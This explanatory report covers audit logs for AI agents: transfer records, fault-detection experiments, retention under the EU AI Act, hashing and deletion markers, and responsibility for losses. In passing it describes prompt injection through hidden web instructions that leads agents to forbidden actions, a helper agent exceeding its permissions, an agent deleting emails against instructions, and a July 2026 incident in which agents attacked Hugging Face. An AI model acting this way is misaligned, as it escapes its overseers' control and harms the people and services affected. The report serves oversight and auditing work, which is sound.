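| Delegation | Task, inputs and permissions passed to another agent, and its result | A helper with too much access |

All eight share one format, with a timestamp, a session identifier and the hash of the previous record. The lineage fields are the most distinctive part, and they identify each piece of text that entered a transfer and each piece that came out. If an agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction and saves part of it as a note in memory, and a later session recalls the note and takes a forbidden action, an auditor can trace the action back to the note and then to the page.

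That connects two sessions only through the text that passed between them. Resuming a task is not one of the eight transfers, and the format has no field for the earlier run. In the refund example, the second run received nothing from the first, so its lineage would not lead back to the 25 payments already made.

### What the fuller record found

To test the format, Shah and Kathrotia built a working version and ran it on 240 trajectories, or sequences of agent steps. Half of them contained no fault. The other 120 contained planted faults in six families of 20:

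- an instruction hidden in outside text, with a fake source
- compaction that dropped a user's constraint
- a merged memory that lost the limits on its use
- an approval that took effect again after a rollback
- a rollback that left the old cache on the server
- a helper agent that broke the limits on its permissions or on untrusted text

They compared their record with two simpler logs, one with spans in the style of OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI and one that listed only tool calls. They then removed groups of fields from their record to see which groups mattered.

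| Record | Faulty trajectories detected | Harmless trajectories flagged | Exact faulty step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry-style spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, checks that need no model | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |
| Without lineage | Not reported | Not reported | 48.3% |
| Without authorisation and cache fields | Not reported | Not reported | 65.0% |
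| Without the changes made by rewriting | Not reported | Not reported | 83.3% |

The OpenTelemetry-style log led to so many false alarms because it had no lasting record of approvals, so approved actions looked unauthorised. Kekatos and colleagues' monitor raised false alarms for the same reason.

The full record located 118 of the 120 faults. Removing lineage left 60 of these unlocated, removing the authorisation and cache fields left 40, and removing the record of rewriting left 18. These losses add up to 118, as we would expect if each family of faults depended on one group of fields. Lineage would account for three families, authorisation and cache for two, and rewriting for the compaction faults.

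The ranking of the fields may mostly reflect the choice of faults. Lineage came first because half of the faults seem to have needed it. If most of the faults had been reused approvals, the authorisation fields would probably have come first.

The experiment's design also accounts for much of the jump to 98.3 per cent. Shah and Kathrotia built the recorder, chose the faults and configured the logs they compared it with. For example, their record has a field for an old cache on the server, which a log of tool calls cannot reveal. A developer could also have added approvals to the OpenTelemetry spans. The experiment is good evidence that a program can find these faults when the log contains the right fields, but not that the same record would reveal 98 per cent of the faults in a company's agents.

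Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers planted the errors in Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark. Deng and colleagues' method found 80.3 per cent of these errors in a sample of 300 text logs, compared with 52.7 per cent on the original benchmark. Jin and colleagues reached 91.4 per cent after training on other logs from Who&When Pro. The new logs may be easier for other reasons too, since random guessing scored about 26 per cent on them, far more than on the original logs.

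For these reasons, the 98.3 per cent shouldn't be compared with the best scores on Who&When. Shah and Kathrotia couldn't use Who&When or TRAIL because those logs leave out the internal transfers their method needs. They say tests on live systems are still needed.

### Time and storage

Recording a transfer takes very little time. Shah and Kathrotia timed 20,000 records, 2,500 for each of eight types of transfer. The median was between 12.5 and 22.1 microseconds for seven of the types, and 81.6 microseconds for compaction, which took longer because the software compares the identifiers before and after. At these speeds, an agent that made 1,000 transfers during a task would spend less than a tenth of a second recording them. The Agent Flight Recorder took 47.6 microseconds per event, which is in the same range.

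The records averaged 524 bytes, so 1,000 transfers need about half a megabyte. A company that runs a million tasks of 1,000 transfers each per day would produce about half a terabyte of records daily. These figures exclude the full texts, which the harness keeps elsewhere, and any screenshots. If an agent works through a graphical interface, the screenshots from 1,000 transfers could take up from hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes.

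Some checks also need a language model, and the timings exclude them. For example, if a summary rewords a user's constraint, simple matching can't tell whether the meaning is the same. The system located 110 of the 120 faults without a model and 118 with one. Each such check requires another model call, and Shah and Kathrotia note that nobody has measured the price or accuracy of these checks on real failures.

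### Three experiments by Nian and colleagues

*Auditable Agents* offers three further pieces of evidence, all from tools that Nian and colleagues helped to build. The first, a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. About 64 per cent concerned tools that accept whatever the model sends without checking it.

They argue that software with such flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This is plausible if an attacker can use a flaw to reach the log, but the scan didn't test that. A tool can accept dangerous input and still record it accurately. The 617 findings therefore count possible security flaws and are weak evidence of how many fields the projects' logs lack.

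The second experiment, which tested a firewall for agents called Aegis, is more useful to someone planning a log. Aegis intercepts each tool call, checks it against policy, and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It signs a record of each decision and adds the record to a hash chain. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly stopped 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. The median delay over 1,000 calls was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 per cent of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds.

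Aegis takes hundreds of times as long as Shah and Kathrotia's recorder, but it also sends each call over a network connection and checks it before it runs. A model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to reply, so users would hardly notice either delay. Aegis records the agent that made the call and its session, but only part of the chain of people and agents behind the request. An auditor might still be unable to find out whose approval a resumed run was using.

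The third experiment tested what an auditor could recover from the agents' final text if the logs were gone. The method uses a secret key to slightly alter each agent's choice of words as it writes. Someone with the keys can later detect the pattern and estimate which agent wrote each passage. With teams of four to six agents, the method attributed between 82 and 87 per cent of tokens correctly. In a harsher test that removed every agent identifier, attribution fell to between 21.5 and 24.5 per cent, compared with at most 4.2 per cent for other methods.

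This method could help settle who wrote a disputed report, but a log of actions is still needed because the final text doesn't show whether a refund went through or who approved it. The method works only if the operator adds the patterns in advance. If an agent keeps the same key after a restart, the patterns can't distinguish its second run from its first.

### What is the link between runs worth?

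None of these experiments removes only the link between one run and the next. Shah and Kathrotia removed whole groups of fields from a record that had no such link. Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for future logs, including a session identifier and an approval identifier, but none of the twelve identifies an earlier session.

The closest evidence comes from a version of Deng and colleagues' test that kept every step and all its evidence but removed the connections showing how an error had spread, along with the explanations of those connections. Accuracy on Who&When fell from 52.7 to 40.2 per cent, so connections can help even when the reader already has every step. But a language model had inferred these connections, and they joined steps within one log. An auditor with two separate logs has a different problem, since she may not know that the other log is relevant.

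A direct test would use tasks that span several runs and change only what the log contains about the earlier run. Researchers could prepare four versions of each task's logs:

| Version | What it contains about the earlier run |
|---|---|
| No link | Only ordinary clues, such as the time, the account and the instruction |
| Task label | The same clues and a shared task identifier |
| Correlation event | The label, the predecessor, its last record, and whether the new run continues, forks from or replaces it |
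| Wrong link | The same fields, but naming the wrong run |

Some tasks would contain a breach that investigators could see only by comparing runs, such as the duplicate refunds or an approval that an earlier run had already used up. Others would contain something that only looks like a breach, such as a second batch of payments that another manager had approved. The researchers would also mix in logs of unrelated tasks from the same account and day, so that the investigators couldn't assume that all the logs belonged together.

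The investigators could be people or AI models. For each task, they would decide which runs belong to it, whether the agent broke the terms of its approval and, if so, at which record. They should be able to answer that the log is insufficient. The researchers would count missed breaches and false accusations separately, since a design that reduces one may increase the other. No person should see two versions of the same task, because they would remember the answer.

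The version without a link must also contain no accidental links. A copied conversation, a reused idempotency key or a hash from the earlier log could each reveal the connection. But researchers who want to know what a correlation event adds to a particular product should leave in whatever that product's logs already contain.

Such a test needn't be large. Suppose that adding a correlation event corrects a wrong verdict in 20 per cent of tasks and makes a right one wrong in 5 per cent. If an AI model judges every task both with and without the event, starting afresh each time, about 85 tasks would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Separate results for forks would require more tasks, and we would expect the event's advantage over a plain task label to be largest for forks.

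An experiment on linking runs has to use tasks that span several runs. In Lu and colleagues' records of software development, only about 14 per cent of tasks covered more than one session. If a link improved verdicts on those tasks by 15 percentage points and did nothing for the rest, the average gain over all tasks would be about 2 points, which could easily go undetected in a general benchmark.

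## Who must keep these records, for how long, and who is answerable?

The EU's AI Act will require companies to log what high-risk AI systems do and to keep the logs for at least six months, but these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed their start from 2 August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

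Most of the agents discussed so far probably fall outside both groups. A company has no logging duty under these articles if it uses an agent to issue refunds or edit code, but it will have one if it uses an agent to screen job applicants.

### What the AI Act requires

The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider has to build in the logging. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, the main logging rule, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people recognise when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and must support monitoring by the provider after sale and by the deployer during use.

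Article 12 lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Sharif's draft treats these four items as required for every high-risk system. Its August 2026 version still gives 2 August 2026 as the date the logging rule takes effect, so it is not a reliable guide to the law.

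Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs, and the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to do the same. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless another law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires of them.

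A company only has to keep logs that are under its control, but several companies may each hold part of an agent's record. The vendor of a hosted agent may have the transcript, its customer the approvals, and a payment company the receipts. All three can meet their duties even if no one keeps records that an investigator could join together.

| System | When the logging duties apply |
|---|---|
| New system for a use in Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
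| New system in a regulated product under Annex I | From 2 August 2028 |
| Safety-related AI in machinery | Under separate rules, which must apply by 2 August 2028 |
| System already on the market at the relevant date | Only after a significant change in its design |
| Older system intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 in any case |

The exception for older systems is broad. A provider that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. But providers of agents often replace the underlying model or add tools. If such an update counts as a significant change in design, the agent could lose the exception and need a log.

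### Does the Act or ISO/IEC 24970 cover tasks with several sessions?

Neither Article 12 nor Article 26 mentions tasks that continue in another session. The closest wording, "period of each use" in the biometric rule, doesn't settle whether a search that crashes and resumes is one use or two.

A regulator could still argue that the general rule requires a link. Article 12 requires logging to help identify situations in which the system presents a risk, and some risks, such as the duplicate refunds, show up only when someone reads the logs of two runs together. The argument seems reasonable, but no court can rule on it until the duties apply.

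Technical standards will probably matter more in practice. The draft of ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for logging in AI systems, requires logging functions to allow tracing of connections between events and log entries (iTeh Standards, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). The requirement applies if tracing is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. A correlation event would be one way to meet it, but the requirement doesn't mention sessions or earlier runs.

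The draft therefore largely leaves the decision to each company's risk assessment. It also requires the company to justify in its technical documentation how it chose which events to log, so an auditor could ask a company that doesn't log restarts to explain why.

*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* later listed it as under publication. Europe is preparing a separate standard, EN 18229-1, which refers to the international one. VDE, a German association for electrical engineering and information technology, says the European standard is meant for harmonisation under the AI Act. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

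Companies may have less than six months to adapt to the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 before the first logging duties begin. iTeh Standards gives its publication date as June 2027.

### Is six months long enough?

The July 2026 incident came to light within days, but a short retention period could still have ruined the investigation. If OpenAI had deleted every transcript after 30 days, the evidence from late May, when staff first saw an agent using a message board, would have been gone before the attack. The transcripts from 7 to 13 July would have been deleted between 6 and 12 August, so most or all of them could have been gone by the outside investigators' third visit, when OpenAI supplied the fuller set. A six-month period would have kept the July transcripts until January.

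Errors that no one complains about can take longer to find. A customer who receives two refunds has little reason to report it, so the company may first notice when an accountant checks the year's payments. If the refunds went out in November and the logs expired in May, an accountant checking in June would find the duplicate payments but no logs to explain them.

Regulators may also act years after an infringement. The European Union's AI Office, which supervises some AI systems directly, has five years to impose a fine, counted from the infringement or, if it continues, from the day it ends. A company that keeps logs only for the legal minimum could therefore face an investigation more than four years after deleting them. Without the logs, the infringement might be harder to prove, but the company might equally have lost evidence that would clear it.

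Sharif recommends keeping logs for 12 months for high-risk systems and six months for others, counted from the end of the session. He estimates that an agent writing 10,000 records a day would produce 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes a year before compression. Five years of records would take 18 to 36 gigabytes, which is cheap to store, though full transcripts and screenshots would need much more space. Privacy is usually a better reason to delete logs than storage cost.

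A retention policy doesn't guarantee that the logs exist, since the agent's software or a user may already have deleted them. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that most medium-sized companies have retention policies but often lack proof that the policies cover the relevant AI systems and that somebody knows how to retrieve the logs.

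### When the predecessor's log has expired

If a company counts the retention period separately for each session, the earliest records of a linked task expire first. Suppose a manager approves the criteria for an agent that screens job applicants. The first session closes on 10 January 2028, and the agent resumes the task in a second session, which closes on 10 April. With a six-month period, the first log expires on 10 July and the second on 10 October. If an applicant complains in August, the second log still has a correlation event that identifies the first session, but the approval was recorded in the first log, which no longer exists.

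The surviving link shows that the first session existed. If someone later finds a backup of the log, the investigator can check it against the hash in the link. But the link doesn't show whether the company deleted the log on schedule or destroyed it to hide something.

The company can avoid this gap by starting the retention period for every log in the chain when the task ends. Shah and Kathrotia recommend a similar rule for memory, under which the harness should keep the part of a conversation that produced a stored note for as long as the note exists. This would preserve the evidence, but if the agent never deletes its notes, the harness would have to keep parts of some conversations forever, which is hard to reconcile with privacy law.

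Another option is to copy the important facts into the later log, as the full correlation event described earlier does for open approvals. The copy remains after the earlier log expires, but the reader has to trust that the harness copied the facts correctly.

The company should also write an expiry record before it deletes a session. The record should include the session's identifier, the number of records, the last hash, the date and the retention rule that applied. If a witness receives it before the deletion, an investigator can later see that the deletion followed a schedule. An expiry record that appears only after a complaint would be much less convincing.

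### Full text or hashes?

Sharif's draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in audit records and requires hashes instead, but the Singapore guidance described earlier recommends that developers log the actual inputs and reasoning.

An agent's inputs can include medical details, customers' addresses, passwords and a company's unpublished plans. If all of that goes into one log, a thief can steal it with a single break-in. The logs that Hugging Face recovered after the July attack, for example, contained stolen credentials.

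Agent logs can also be used to monitor employees. A developer's transcripts show when she worked, what she asked for and which mistakes she made. One Claude Code user was building a tool to turn their own session files into a daily journal, and an employer could do the same with every employee's files. Correlation events would make this easier because they link one day's work to the next. Under the European Commission's text of Article 26, employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The rule doesn't give workers control over how long the employer keeps the logs or who reads them.

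Investigators also have a strong case for keeping the full text. When an agent deleted emails after compaction, the important question was whether the model had received the user's instruction not to delete them. Nobody can determine that from a hash unless someone has kept the text. Likewise, a hash of the model's reasoning would not have helped the investigators who wanted to know why agents attacked Hugging Face.

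#### What a hash can and can't hide

Sharif's claim that nobody can reverse a hash to recover the original data is true only of long text that nobody can guess. If the text is short or predictable, someone can hash every possibility and look for a match. A computer that tests a billion hashes per second could try all ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers in ten seconds.

This weakness also helps auditors. In Sharif's format, the refund log would contain a hash of each payment's details instead of the order number. Identical payments have identical hashes, so an auditor could still find the 25 duplicates, unless the details included something that changed each time, such as a new idempotency key. An auditor who knew the format and the amounts could also hash the 40 approved refunds and compare the hashes with the log. But if the agent had paid someone not on the list, the auditor would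 know only that the payment matched none of the approved ones.

A keyed hash is safer because the recorder mixes in a secret, and nobody can test guesses without it. Shah and Kathrotia suggest using keyed hashes for fixed identifiers and keeping any text that reviewers need in an encrypted or access-controlled store. Sharif also allows a separate store of raw data for debugging, linked to the log by record identifier. Both positions are therefore compatible with a log that contains no raw text, provided the text is stored elsewhere and the right people can read it.

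| What the company keeps | What an investigator can do | Main privacy risk |
|---|---|---|
| Plain hashes only | Confirm a text that someone else produces | Others can guess short texts |
| Keyed hashes only | The same, with the key | A stolen key allows guessing |
| Hashes, with the text in a protected store | Read the text and check it against the log | Misuse or theft of the store |
| Full text in the log | Read everything in one place | Everyone with the log sees everything |

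Screenshots are harder to handle because an agent that works through websites often acts on a page that will look different the next day. If the screenshot is deleted, its hash can't show what the agent saw. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing only the relevant part of the screen or removing personal details before archiving it. Both protect privacy, but someone has to decide what is relevant before knowing what will go wrong.

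### How deletion markers work

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people require a company to erase their personal data in some circumstances. Deleting a record outright would break the hash chain. Under Sharif's draft, the company therefore replaces the record with a tombstone, a marker showing that a record existed and why the company removed it. Companies have 30 days to do this after a request.

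Suppose record 31 in a refund log contains a customer's email, and its hash is 2e9a. Record 32 stores that hash as its link to the record before:

```
record  content                       previous hash
30      refund order=114 paid         6d11
31      email to customer of 114      c08f
32      refund order=115 paid         2e9a
```

After a deletion request, the log looks like this:

```
record  content                       previous hash  original hash
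30      refund order=114 paid         6d11
31      deleted, reason=gdpr_art17    c08f           2e9a
32      refund order=115 paid         2e9a
```

The marker's contents differ from those of record 31, so its hash is no longer 2e9a, which would normally count as tampering. The marker therefore keeps the original hash in a separate field, and the checking software uses that value to reconnect the chain. The reader can still check records 30 and 32, and can see what type of action record 31 described and when it took place.

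The reader can no longer check what the customer's email contained. The tombstone may keep the original digital signature, but nobody can verify it without the signed text. The original outcome disappears too, because the draft sets the outcome of every tombstone to "success". If record 31 had described a failed or forbidden action, someone counting outcomes would now count it as a success.

A more serious problem is that the chain doesn't protect the marker. Record 32 depends only on the original hash in the marker, 2e9a, so anyone who can edit the log could change the reason or the date without breaking the chain. They could also replace the record of an unauthorised refund with a marker that gives a privacy request as the reason. To prevent this, whenever the company deletes something, it could add a new record at the end of the log containing the marker's hash and the name of whoever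 approved the deletion. Later records and any witness would then protect the marker too.

The draft also recommends keeping a fingerprint of the erased content if the original record had one. If the customer has a copy of the email, she can use the fingerprint to prove that her copy matches the original. But someone could guess a short text and check the guess against the fingerprint, so the fingerprint may still reveal data the company was supposed to erase. Sharif partly recognises this risk, since he tells companies to look for personal data even in hashed form.

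Encryption offers another way to erase content. The Agent Flight Recorder, for example, encrypts each event with its own key. If a chain covers the encrypted text, the company can make an event unreadable by destroying its key, as long as no one has kept a copy. This leaves every hash intact and doesn't require a tombstone.

Erasing a correlation event does more damage than erasing most other records, because it can permanently remove the link between two runs. Sharif's tombstone has no field for the earlier run's identity. Developers should therefore keep names and free text out of correlation events and refer to people by identifiers they can look up elsewhere.

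### Who may read the logs?

Regulators will have the clearest right to see these records. The European Union amended its AI Act so that public bodies protecting fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can request information through the authority that supervises the AI system. That authority must ask the provider or deployer for it if necessary. The bodies also keep any powers they have under other laws to ask companies directly.

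The AI Office, whose responsibilities include AI built into very large online platforms and search engines, can request information and inspect premises. If a company refuses to cooperate, the office can impose penalties of up to 5 per cent of the company's average daily turnover for each day of delay. It can also fine a company for supplying incomplete or misleading information, which gives companies a reason to disclose the whole chain of sessions instead of only the session a regulator names.

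People affected by an agent's decisions have less access. Under Article 26, a deployer must tell a job applicant that it is using a high-risk system to help decide on her application, but the article doesn't give her a right to read the log. Data protection law may entitle her to the personal data about her in the log, but the rest may contain other applicants' data or the company's secrets.

Outside investigators often need a company's invitation. After the July attack, the researchers from METR and Redwood Research relied on OpenAI to select transcripts, and its first selection left out the sources of most attack-related messages. Independent investigators therefore need to choose their own samples, and the company has to suspend routine deletion as soon as it learns of an incident. Someone also has to decide who may redact the findings, since the company has both secrets to protect and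 an interest in looking good.

Access can also require the consent of more than one institution. Shah and Kathrotia describe a national system in China that links each agent to a verified legal owner. Two public agencies hold separate parts of the link, and an investigator needs a separate legal order for each to identify the owner. A company could apply the same idea to its logs. For example, the auditor could hold the hashes, and a staff representative could hold one of the two keys needed to read the transcripts. This would make casual surveillance harder, but it would also slow down an urgent investigation.

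### What a complete log leaves undecided

A complete, linked log can show which run acted and whose approval it used, but not how to divide responsibility. In the duplicate refunds example, such a log would show that a health check restarted the agent after the crash and that the harness gave the second run the instruction without the history. This would rule out some explanations, such as the manager clicking the button twice or somebody approving another batch.

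The log doesn't establish who should bear the loss. The company could blame the harness's developer for not restoring the history. That developer could reply that it had told customers in its manual to use idempotency keys, and the company could answer that the manual was unclear. The model's developer could point out that the model followed its instruction. All three could accept every line of the log and still disagree about what each of them should have done.

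To settle that, an investigator needs evidence from outside the log, such as contracts, manuals and training records. For example, the log may show that a named employee approved a decision two seconds after receiving it. That is suspicious, but it doesn't show whether she had the training to judge the decision or the authority to stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with both. IAPP says an organisational chart is not enough to prove this. A company should be able to identify the reviewer and show what she could decide, what would make her intervene and how she would escalate a problem.

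The AI Act gives some duties to providers and others to deployers, so a log can help show which of them broke a rule. But a breach of a regulatory duty doesn't automatically determine who owes compensation to whom.

There may also be a deeper obstacle to assigning responsibility. Shah and Kathrotia cite a mathematical analysis, *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026), which models people and AI agents working together as a system of causes and effects. In this model, no rule for assigning responsibility can meet four basic requirements at once if the team's combined autonomy passes a threshold and its members influence one another in a loop. Audits and human oversight can't fix this unless they also restrict the agents' autonomy.

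A simpler example shows how such requirements can conflict. Suppose we hold people responsible only for harm they could have foreseen, but also insist that somebody is responsible for every harm. A manager changes an instruction because of an agent's report, the agent changes its plan in response, and after many rounds they cause a loss nobody could have foreseen. We then have to give up one of the principles. More detailed logs would show each step, but would not make the loss any more foreseeable at the time.

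Legal systems already give up the first principle in some cases. For example, they make employers pay for certain mistakes by their staff even when the employers did nothing wrong. A legislature could do the same for companies that deploy agents. This result applies only above its threshold of autonomy, and an agent that pays refunds from a fixed list may well be below it.

Companies can also agree in advance on who pays for what. A contract might make the deployer pay for actions it approved, and the harness's developer pay for actions repeated because a restart lost the history. A linked log would help them apply the contract, since the correlation event would show whether a refund came from the approved run or from a faulty restart.
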